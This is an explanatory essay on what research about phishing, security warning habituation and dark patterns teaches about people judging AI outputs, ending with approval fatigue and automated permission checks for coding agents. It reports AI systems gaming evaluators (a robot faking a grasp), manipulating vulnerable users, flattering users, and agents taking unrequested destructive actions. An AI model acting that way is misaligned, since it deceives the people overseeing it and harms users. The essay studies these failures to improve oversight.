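# What research on phishing, security warnings and dark patterns teaches about judging AI outputs

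## Security research on deceived users, and the people who judge AI outputs

Researchers in computer security and consumer protection study how people respond to messages and screens designed to mislead them, such as phishing emails and the manipulative interfaces known as dark patterns, and to the security warnings meant to protect them. People who rate, approve or rely on AI outputs may be in a similar position, because developers train many AI systems by rewarding outputs that people approve. A person judging these outputs may therefore resemble the target of a phishing email more than the operator of a faulty machine. The two need different kinds of help, because an operator can learn where the machine goes wrong, while a phishing target can also learn but faces a sender who can adapt in response.

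Phishing means sending messages, usually emails, that pose as coming from a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or hand over a password. The lure is the story the message tells to get the click, such as an unpaid invoice, a parcel stuck at the depot or an urgent request from the boss. According to *Many phish in the 𝒞*, phishing campaigns exploit the emotional and intuitive side of decision making, so someone who could spot the fake on a careful reading may still click on it between two meetings. People can also make the opposite mistake and take genuine email for phishing. An employee who deletes every email avoids phishing but loses the messages they need for work. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built a test of 40 emails that counts both kinds of error.

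A security warning is a message from a browser, phone or operating system that interrupts someone before a risky step, such as opening a website whose identity the browser cannot confirm. The person can usually turn back or carry on. Carrying on is harmless most of the time, and after enough of these warnings people hardly notice them. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences. A long run of harmless warnings is enough to cause it, even without an attacker, and a warning about a real danger then looks the same as the harmless ones before it.

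A dark pattern, also called a deceptive pattern, is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a newspaper might let people subscribe with one click but make them phone an office to cancel, or a cookie banner might have a bright button for accepting everything and put the option to refuse two screens down. Here the deceiver is often a legitimate company, and the user often wants the product. The company's staff may not even have set out to trick anyone. A team that spends a year testing pairs of page versions on live visitors, each time keeping whichever gets more sign-ups, will end up with a misleading page if misleading versions get more sign-ups.

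### How people come to judge AI outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has something in common with that team's year of testing. It trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) breaks it into two parts. First, human annotators read a question with two candidate answers from a language model and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the usual version the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

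P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of two means that people choose A about 88% of the time. In the second part, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. According to the same work, RLHF makes models more helpful and more truthful, but nothing in the procedure checks whether the preferred answer is true unless the annotator does.

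Too much reinforcement learning can make a language model drift into nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly, so developers add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behavior. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this penalty and then a harder problem: annotators who cannot fully follow an answer may mark down a correct one, or rate a wrong one highly because it looks convincing. The penalty does much less to prevent this, since the earlier model might also have written a plausible wrong answer. This is part of the general problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves.

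A judge here is anyone, paid annotator or not, who decides whether to accept, approve, rate or act on a message, a screen or an AI output. Ordinary chatbot users can become raters without giving it much thought. OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update to ChatGPT had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission, made after it withdrew the update, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when the user is wrong.

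Other judges approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files or running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this user has to do their own work while supervising the agent's steps faster than anyone can comfortably read. A third group asks a chatbot for advice, for example about a symptom or a contract, and acts on the answer. All three groups judge optimized outputs, meaning AI outputs that training or selection has shaped to score well with a judge, whether or not they are correct.

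### Errors that do not adapt to the person checking

Psychologists and engineers were studying people who supervise machines long before any of this. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, where people rely on it too much and stop monitoring it properly, from disuse, where they neglect it, commonly because of false alarms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traced complacency to workload, finding that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

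This research is about real failures, and much of it applies to AI. But it generally assumes that the machine's errors do not adapt to the person checking for them. A radar that shows rain clouds as aircraft will keep doing so whether or not the controller catches the error, so the controller can learn to check more carefully when it rains.

Learning of that kind needs feedback, though, and people who take advice from AI often get none. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant. The researchers had instructed some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable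 assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. The questions were hard (students in a pretest got 47% right, with two options to choose from), so participants had little knowledge of their own to check against, but that lack of knowledge is also why people ask for advice.

So even an error that stays the same can be difficult to learn to recognize. Approval-based training may also change which errors appear. If an annotator catches 77 of 100 wrong answers, those 77 get low ratings, and training makes answers like them rarer. The other 23 get good ratings, so training makes answers like them more common. The annotator is no worse at the job than before, but a larger share of the remaining wrong answers are now the kind this annotator misses.

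An early case shows that an AI system can mislead its evaluators with little scheming. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on people's choices between short clips of behavior. In one task, as OpenAI described it, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators mistook this for a grasp and rewarded it. To address this, the team added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which gave the evaluators more information than a request to be more careful would have.

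Unlike a radar, a language model can also adapt to individual people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated and the feedback was easy to game, the study shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

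Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that connects the two literatures. A tired overseer approves quickly because the explanation is fluent. If developers then count the approval as a success, training favors confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less attentive. In their words, the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." They argue that this loop can occur but have not measured it in a working system.

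In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) study deliberate attacks on people's trust in AI. They write that earlier work attributed misplaced trust to model errors or innocent design flaws. The researchers had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. More than 200 participants reported almost as much trust in these as in honest explanations of correct answers. The explanations that worked best read like an expert's, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence. Because they asked for misleading text, their study shows how people react to it but not whether ordinary training produces it.

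The comparison with phishing holds only in part. A phisher wants the password, while a developer usually wants correct answers and loses customers over wrong ones. The 77 errors that the annotator caught are also a real improvement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats a split between the measured reward and the actual goal as something to test for, not as an inevitable result of stronger training, since the two can also improve together. It also notes that some methods replace part of the human feedback with feedback from another model, although people still make choices that shape that feedback. With those methods, some of the blind spots that training would find are the other model's.

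Phishers target the people who receive their messages, whereas a model is trained to satisfy annotators, who may not be the people who later rely on its outputs. The errors that remain after training will fool a doctor or a programmer only if that person misses the same things the annotators missed, which will not always happen. But some weaknesses are widely shared. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and an inaccurate output with those features would fool most people.

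### Telling a worse judge from a better fake

If people start approving more wrong answers, they may have grown careless, or the wrong answers may have become more convincing. Researchers can't separate these explanations by counting mistakes, but they can at least partly do so with signal detection theory. The theory began in the study of the senses and has since been applied to memory, phishing and the oversight of AI.

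*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) sets out the theory roughly as follows. Each item gives the judge some amount of evidence that something is wrong with it, measured on a single scale. Good items mostly fall low on the scale and bad items mostly fall higher, but each group spreads out in a bell curve and the curves overlap. The judge flags every item above a cut-off called the criterion. A flagged bad item is a hit, and a flagged good item is a false alarm. A bad item that gets through is a miss, and the share of bad items missed is the false approval rate.

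Two numbers then describe the judge. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the judge's general readiness to accept or reject, whatever the item, and it shows in where the cut-off sits. In the simple version, where both curves have the same width, researchers get d′ from two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

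Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the good items are centered at 0 and the bad items at 1.5, d′ is 1.5. A neutral judge sets the cut-off halfway, at 0.75, and flags 77% of the bad items and 23% of the good ones.

| The judge and the items | d′ | Cut-off | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 23% |
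| Same items, more suspicious judge | 1.5 | 0.25 | 89% | 40% | 11% |
| Better fakes, judge does not notice | 0.5 | 0.75 | 40% | 23% | 60% |
| Better fakes, neutral judge | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Better fakes, very suspicious judge | 0.5 | −0.25 | 77% | 60% | 23% |

If a stern talk about fraud lowers the judge's cut-off by half a unit, the judge flags 89% of the bad items but also 40% of the good ones. The detection rate makes the talk look like a success, although discrimination has not changed, so a single rate is a poor measure. Skinner and Giesbrecht raise this problem in research on vigilance, where a falling detection rate may mean that people see less or only that they have become more reluctant to raise the alarm. The same problem applies to phishing programs that count only clicks on fake emails, the measure used in a large trial on hospital staff. Clicks can fall because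 people recognize phishing or because they have stopped trusting email.

The lower half of the table shows the case to worry about with optimized outputs, where the bad items have improved until d′ is only 0.5. A judge who keeps the old cut-off without noticing the change catches 40% of the bad items. A neutral judge, whose cut-off has moved to the new midpoint, flags 60% of the bad items and 40% of the good. A more suspicious judge can restore the old false approval rate by catching 77% of the bad items again, but must then reject most of the good items too, and few people with work to do will keep that up for long. Researchers have looked for this pattern directly by training language models to win people's approval and then counting the wrong answers that people approved.

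Comparing two answers is somewhat easier for annotators than judging one alone. Under the same assumptions, an annotator shown one good and one bad answer prefers the good one 86% of the time when d′ is 1.5, and 64% when it is 0.5. If bad answers came to look better than good ones on average, d′ would become negative, and the annotators' choices would train the model to give worse answers.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats AI monitoring in the same way. The latter lists poor interfaces, too little viewing time, and gaps in attention and training among the reasons overseers miss problems. A low d′ can therefore reflect the items and the screen as well as the judge, and the white lines in the robot's scene raised d′ without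 anyone retraining the evaluators. But d′ doesn't show what caused a drop in discrimination. *Many phish in the 𝒞* objects that the usual models combine the effects of different persuasion tactics into one value, so researchers can't tell which tactic was responsible.

How often a judge's flags are right also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are in fact bad. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 1% of them, ten, are harmful. The judge detects 80% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones, a d′ of about 2.1, which is better than anyone in the table. This judge flags 8 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones, so about 7% of its flags are right. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with few false positives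 will mostly go off when no crash is coming. Drivers dislike these false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley name designers' neglect of the base rate as a frequent reason people end up ignoring alarms.

A low base rate also makes approval the sensible habit. Someone who approves all 1,000 actions without reading them is right 99% of the time. With a d′ of 1.5, a judge who wanted only to be right as often as possible would set the cut-off so high that they caught about one harmful action in a hundred. The halfway cut-off is the best choice only if missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as objecting needlessly. For a deleted database it may well be that bad, but the person clicking "approve" does not feel the difference day to day. Training on approval could lower both the base rate and d′, because it removes the errors that are easy to see. The remaining errors are then rarer and harder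 to tell from good outputs. Total harm may well fall, but a person is also less likely to catch the errors that are left.

A result from research on phishing, security warnings or dark patterns may not hold for AI outputs if it depends on something they lack, such as a warning box that looks the same every time. Before applying a result to AI, we need to know what the researchers found, what mechanism produced it, and whether that mechanism also exists when people judge AI outputs. We also need to know whether the study measured discrimination, meaning how well people told deceptive items from genuine ones, or only how often they clicked.

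## How people stop noticing security warnings

Much of the earlier research inferred habituation to security warnings from behavior. When people dismissed a warning or said they had seen it before, researchers concluded that repetition had dulled their attention. The few researchers who measured attention directly did so in a single session, so they couldn't tell whether it recovers after a night's rest. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two longer experiments, one using brain scans over five days and another on participants' own phones over three weeks.

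### Five days in a scanner

The scanner experiment had 15 participants, aged 19 to 29. The researchers lost a sixteenth participant because of a machine fault. Each participant had a brain scan at the same time each day for five consecutive days. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain, and an eye tracker recorded where participants looked. They saw 260 images a day for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was.

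Of these images, 160 were security warnings, made up of 40 different warnings shown four times each. Half of the 40 looked the same every time. The other half were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed between showings, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images were screenshots of ordinary software, 20 of them new each day. The researchers used the new screenshots to separate habituation from fatigue, because tired participants would have responded less to those too.

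Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. More than half of the fall came between the first day and the second. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas also declined as warnings repeated within a session. Attention partly recovered overnight. Participants made about 0.37 more stops on a warning's first showing of the day than on its last showing the day before, too few to offset the overall decline. This recovery seemed to shrink over the week in the eye-tracking data, but the brain data did not confirm this.

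Polymorphic warnings held attention only modestly better. In the researchers' statistical model, each further showing within a day reduced the number of stops by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a polymorphic one. Over the whole week, attention to polymorphic warnings declined only about a fifth more slowly. The researchers had expected it to recover more overnight, but it did not.

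The same group, based at Brigham Young University, had already found that much of the loss comes almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, reported a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centers at the second exposure to a warning, and smaller declines after that. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, then showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. The brain's response to both kinds of image was still falling at the sixth showing. Some areas, including one that researchers link to fear and anxiety, responded more strongly to the warnings, but that response also weakened with repetition at much the same rate. Apparently people habituate to warnings even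 though they are about danger.

### Why a repeated warning fades

Neuroscientists call this weakening of the brain's response "repetition suppression." According to the theory that Vance and colleagues use, the brain forms a mental model of a warning the first time someone sees it. When the warning appears again, the brain automatically compares it with that model. If they match, the brain responds less, and the eyes look at fewer parts of the image because memory supplies the rest. Each match strengthens the model, so the response keeps shrinking. After a day without the warning, the model fades a little and the response partly recovers.

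Researchers still disagree about why the brain responds less to a repeated warning. Some think neurons that have just fired need time before they can respond fully again, while others think the brain responds less to whatever it expects to see. Kirwan and colleagues cite evidence for both. If expectation matters, designers would do better to vary warnings unpredictably than to use a regular cycle of colors, which people could come to expect.

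Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) conclude in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that the root cause of people's loss of attention is an automatic response of the brain, not "willful carelessness". In support of this, the people in the scanner rated 99.8% of the images, and rated warnings as more severe than ordinary software, so they were doing what the researchers had asked even as they looked less. But this only excuses the loss of attention. Someone can notice a warning and still click "OK", out of habit or because they have decided to take the risk.

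Changing a warning's appearance helps because the new image no longer matches the viewer's mental model of the warning, and the response partly returns. The mental model also stays weaker because people see each version less often. Changing only the words may not be enough. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

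### Three weeks on people's own phones

People who look at a warning less might still obey it, because they recognize it and already know what to do. To test this, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students it had nothing to do with the research. Each weekday the students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

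The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules and were warned that they could lose course credit if they broke them too often. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to count. They saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, and a little over a third of these listed a forbidden permission.

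At the start, the students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while the 47 who saw polymorphic warnings refused 76%.

Poor comprehension probably didn't cause this decline, since in a survey at the end the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. However, no app did any harm, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. The researchers reply that the apps were just as harmless for the group with polymorphic warnings, which kept refusing most of them. That is a good argument that harmlessness didn't cause the 21-point gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain the 11 points that the polymorphic group lost. Those students may have got used to the changing designs or noticed that nothing bad happened.

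The published result also counts only refusals of risky apps. It leaves out refusals of safe apps, so it can't show whether polymorphic warnings helped students tell risky apps from safe ones or just made them warier of every app.

Three weeks is also too short to show that the remedy lasts. The polymorphic group's refusals were declining too, a little under half as fast as the other group's (the log-odds of refusing fell by 0.012 per warning, against 0.027). At that rate, the polymorphic group would have reached 55% after about seven weeks. The decline might have leveled off before then, or sped up once the designs ran out. The researchers had made 16 designs and rotated them in sets of four, with a new set every four days, which was enough for 16 working days. The experiment lasted 15. A company whose product people use for years would have to keep inventing new designs or hope that people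 forget the old ones.

Showing fewer warnings may be the longer-lasting remedy. In the same experiment, the odds that a student refused a risky app were roughly twice as high after a break of a day or more.

### What browser users do

Five warnings a day is far more than most people get from their browser, and there the evidence is more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with Google Chrome or Mozilla Firefox. The data covered 25.4 million warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013. Some appeared when a website was on a list of known malware or phishing sites. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm that it had a private connection to the real website. The researchers calculated how often people clicked through to the site anyway:

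| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded malware and phishing warnings most of the time, and these warnings were almost always right, since the list of dangerous sites behind them contained very few safe ones. But a misconfigured server or the log-in page of a café's Wi-Fi can trigger an SSL warning, and Google's engineers believe that such false alarms are much more common than attacks. Chrome also gave malware warnings about respectable websites that had loaded something from a listed site, such as an advertisement. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people who trusted the website did not believe the warning, which would help explain why the share of malware warnings that Chrome users ignored varied between 11% and 25% from week to week.

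Design also matters, though by less than the gap between 33% and 70% suggests. Firefox by default remembered that someone had accepted a site's certificate (the file a site uses to prove its identity), while Chrome asked again at every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate, but accepts another site's faulty certificate and visits that site nine times. Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings, or 90%, and Firefox one in two, or 50%, for the same behavior. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Google researchers later estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

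The extra clicks that Firefox required seem to have made little difference. About 85% of the people who reached its last confirmation box confirmed. Akhawe and Felt think people may decide once, when they first see the warning, and then click through the remaining steps.

Akhawe and Felt also found a pattern that looks like habituation. The most common SSL error in Chrome, an unrecognized certificate issuer, made up 56% of the SSL warnings. People clicked through it 82% of the time, and about half of those click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds. For an expired certificate, a much rarer error, people clicked through 57% of the time and took longer. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as warning fatigue, but the click data fit another explanation equally well. A site whose certificate has an unrecognized issuer triggers the warning at every visit, so its regular visitors have good reason to think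 it a false alarm. An expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked properly the week before, and a sudden change deserves more thought.

### What browser makers changed

Google then tried to write a warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) removed the technical terms, shortened the text and simplified it to about a sixth-grade reading level. In their new design, a bright blue button took people back to safety, and people had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing. Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", because it makes the recommended choice obvious even to someone who doesn't read the text.

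In a field experiment, people turned back at 31% of the old warnings and 58% of the new ones. When the new text appeared in the old design, they turned back at 32%, so almost all of the improvement came from the design. After the new warning reached all Chrome users in August 2014, the share of warnings at which people turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% around the end of the year. As the new warning became less novel, the researchers saw no sign of the decline that Vance and colleagues found at nearly five warnings a day, but most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month.

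The new text hardly improved comprehension. Asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, 49% of survey respondents correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware". That was better than the 38% for the old text, but no better than guessing. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% knew that the risk was to their bank statements. Most thought everything was at risk, including the documents on their computer. In a later set of slides, Felt concluded that "Opinionated design works where text fails."

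The redesign got more people to turn back without teaching them when they should. In signal detection terms, that looks like a change in response bias, though the researchers could not measure discrimination because they could not tell real attacks from false alarms. If most SSL warnings are false alarms, most of the additional people who turned back gave up a harmless page. That may be acceptable, since turning back is a small inconvenience and an attack can do a lot of harm. The tradeoff would be worse for AI outputs, where a design that made people reject more answers would also make them reject more good ones. The redesign also hid one choice and brightened another, as many dark patterns do. Felt and colleagues were aware of the risk and wanted to convince people rather than trick them. They watched Chrome's help pages for complaints from users who could not find the link to proceed.

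Google also reduced the number of repeated warnings. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, tested how long Chrome should store a person's decision to override a warning. Storing it briefly causes more false alarms, but storing it longer gives an attacker more time if the decision was wrong. Across six policies, people heeded between 56% and 70% of warnings. Some of that difference is probably arithmetic, as in the example of the site visited nine times, so the difference alone does not prove that people read the remaining warnings more carefully. Chrome 45 stored the decision for a fixed period but deleted it early if the site later presented a valid certificate.

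Mozilla made similar changes to Firefox. *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a warning page with plainer language, a section on what the user can do and an "Advanced" button. A company can lose customers by warning them too forcefully, and one goal of the redesign was to stop people switching to another browser when they met an error.

Usage statistics show what people clicked but not why. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) therefore surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when a real warning appeared, asking why they heeded or ignored it. By then, redesigns had led more people to heed warnings, but earlier research suggested that many still did not understand what the warnings meant.

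### Habituation, false alarms and poor comprehension

People often use "warning fatigue" to cover three different explanations for why a warning fails: people no longer notice it, they notice it but have learned that it is usually wrong, or they do not understand it. All three can lead people to click past a warning, but they call for different remedies. They also lead to different predictions about notices such as "AI can make mistakes", which many chatbots display permanently near the conversation.

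Habituation depends on how often people see a notice and how little it changes. If habituation is the main problem, regular users will stop seeing the notice on AI answers within days, however reliable the answers are. Someone who returns after a month away will notice it more, and a new color or position will bring back some attention for a while. A permanent notice is close to the worst case because it never changes and never goes away long enough for attention to recover. It appears at a frequency closer to that of the students' app store than to that of Chrome's monthly warning. The same is true of the approval prompts of AI coding agents, where researchers have also looked for a decline in scrutiny.

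The false-alarm explanation is that people stop heeding a warning that often appears when nothing is wrong. Weinberger and Felt trace the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who argued in 1984 that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible. The notice "AI can make mistakes" is always true, but it appears with every answer, right or wrong, so a user who ignores it loses no information about which answers to check. If this explanation is right, a new color would do little once the surprise wore off, and people would pay even less attention as the answers improved, because the notice would appear with correct answers more often.

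A more selective notice should do better. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the developer can put a notice on just 100 answers that include 25 of the wrong ones. Then 25% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with less than 3% of the unmarked ones. People would have a reason to pay attention to the notice, as they did with malware warnings. But they might also trust the unmarked answers too much, including the 25 that are wrong.

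If poor comprehension is the problem, people may see the notice and believe it but not know what to do about it. They might expect mistakes to look like mistakes, and so check a clumsy sentence but trust a fluent paragraph with an invented reference. Better wording could correct that belief, but the Chrome experiment suggests that wording alone would do little to change what people do. The new text raised correct answers about the source of the threat by more than 11 points, but adherence by only about one. The browser warning also gave people a safe button to press, while a general notice about mistakes has no equivalent unless the developer adds one, such as a link to the passage that an answer relies on.

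Experiments could separate these explanations by varying the notice's appearance, which answers carry it, and its wording, one at a time. Researchers would also need to record how people treat correct answers. This is easier in studies of chatbot warning labels than it was for Google with SSL warnings, because the experimenters know which answers are wrong.

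## Approval prompts from AI coding agents

An approval prompt from an AI coding agent is much more like a browser warning than a chatbot's permanent notice is. It interrupts the user, requires a click and reappears in the same box, sometimes hundreds of times a day. The agent asks for approval because some of its commands can do lasting damage, such as deleting a database or sending a password to an outside server.

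A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent can read and search the project freely, but before it runs a command, it shows the command to the developer and waits for approval. The developer can allow the command once, allow it and all similar commands from then on, or refuse. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, approving so many commands leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers can avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little harm, but a sandbox takes work to set up. They can also switch the prompts off, which leaves them with no protection.

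The commands that most need to be refused can look like ordinary work. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the person may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To refuse the command, a developer would have had to notice that it applied to the shared server.

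### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how well people catch such commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

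The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic had built to take over these decisions, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow from those:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
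| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People's refusal rate for the dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode relies on a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then decides whether the user authorized the action. A fast first pass leans toward blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what this model reads so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. In an earlier test, auto mode did worse than 89%, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, mostly because it treated something the user had said as permission for more than the user meant. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic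 advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

### How much the result proves

Anthropic published the tester study to justify a product change. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without stopping. The company therefore had a reason to want people to do badly. A modest bias in the choice of commands could not have reversed a score of 800 to 6. But different commands or testers could easily have changed the 13.6%, which is the figure that matters for approval fatigue.

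The testers had no project of their own to lose, so a tester who approved a destructive command may have reasoned, correctly, that there was nothing to destroy. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about agent permissions, and 82% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

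Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that did serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database or worse, without an explicit request from the user, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users had something at stake, but they had also chosen which mode to use. Developers may prefer to approve by hand when a job is risky, in which case manual sessions would contain more harm even if people reviewed them well.

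Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. This is weaker evidence of careless approval than it seems, because even a perfect judge would approve nearly every prompt if harmful commands were rare. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were broad. About 43% of users let the agent run anything through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command, and another 5% allowed every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Someone who writes such a rule has noticed the prompts and decided that they aren't worth the interruption, so this isn't habituation in the sense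 of responding less to a prompt after seeing it many times. The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that people had not already turned off.

The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught is the best evidence for habituation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the faster clickers. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Habituation could explain some of those early misses only if it set in within a few prompts, which brain scans of people looking at warnings suggest is possible, or if the testers were already used to such prompts.

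Rarity could produce the same decline. People who search for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, an effect that psychologists have studied in airport baggage checks and cancer screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40% or more. People could still distinguish targets from non-targets about as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. Feedback after each decision seems to strengthen this shift. A developer gets similar feedback each time an approved command runs without trouble, and after 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

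Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, and even that figure might not show whether they had become more reluctant to object or had stopped reading some prompts. Suppose testers start with a d′ of 1.5 and catch 17% of dangerous commands. Under the usual signal-detection assumptions, they would refuse about 0.7% of harmless ones. If growing reluctance to object then cut their catches to 5%, they would refuse fewer than 0.1% of harmless commands. If their catches fell to 5% because they had stopped reading about seven in ten of the prompts they used to read, they would refuse about 0.2%. Refusals of harmless commands would be rare in both cases, so the difference could be hard to detect.

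The two explanations may overlap. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with rare targets. If the same happens with approval prompts, people's attention drifts because the rarity of danger makes the task dull.

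### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of commands, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The difference might only mean that more of the plans are bad. An agent can easily misread a vague request, and rejecting its plan may just be a way to ask for a better one. Still, users who reject 39% of plans haven't fallen into approving whatever the agent shows them.

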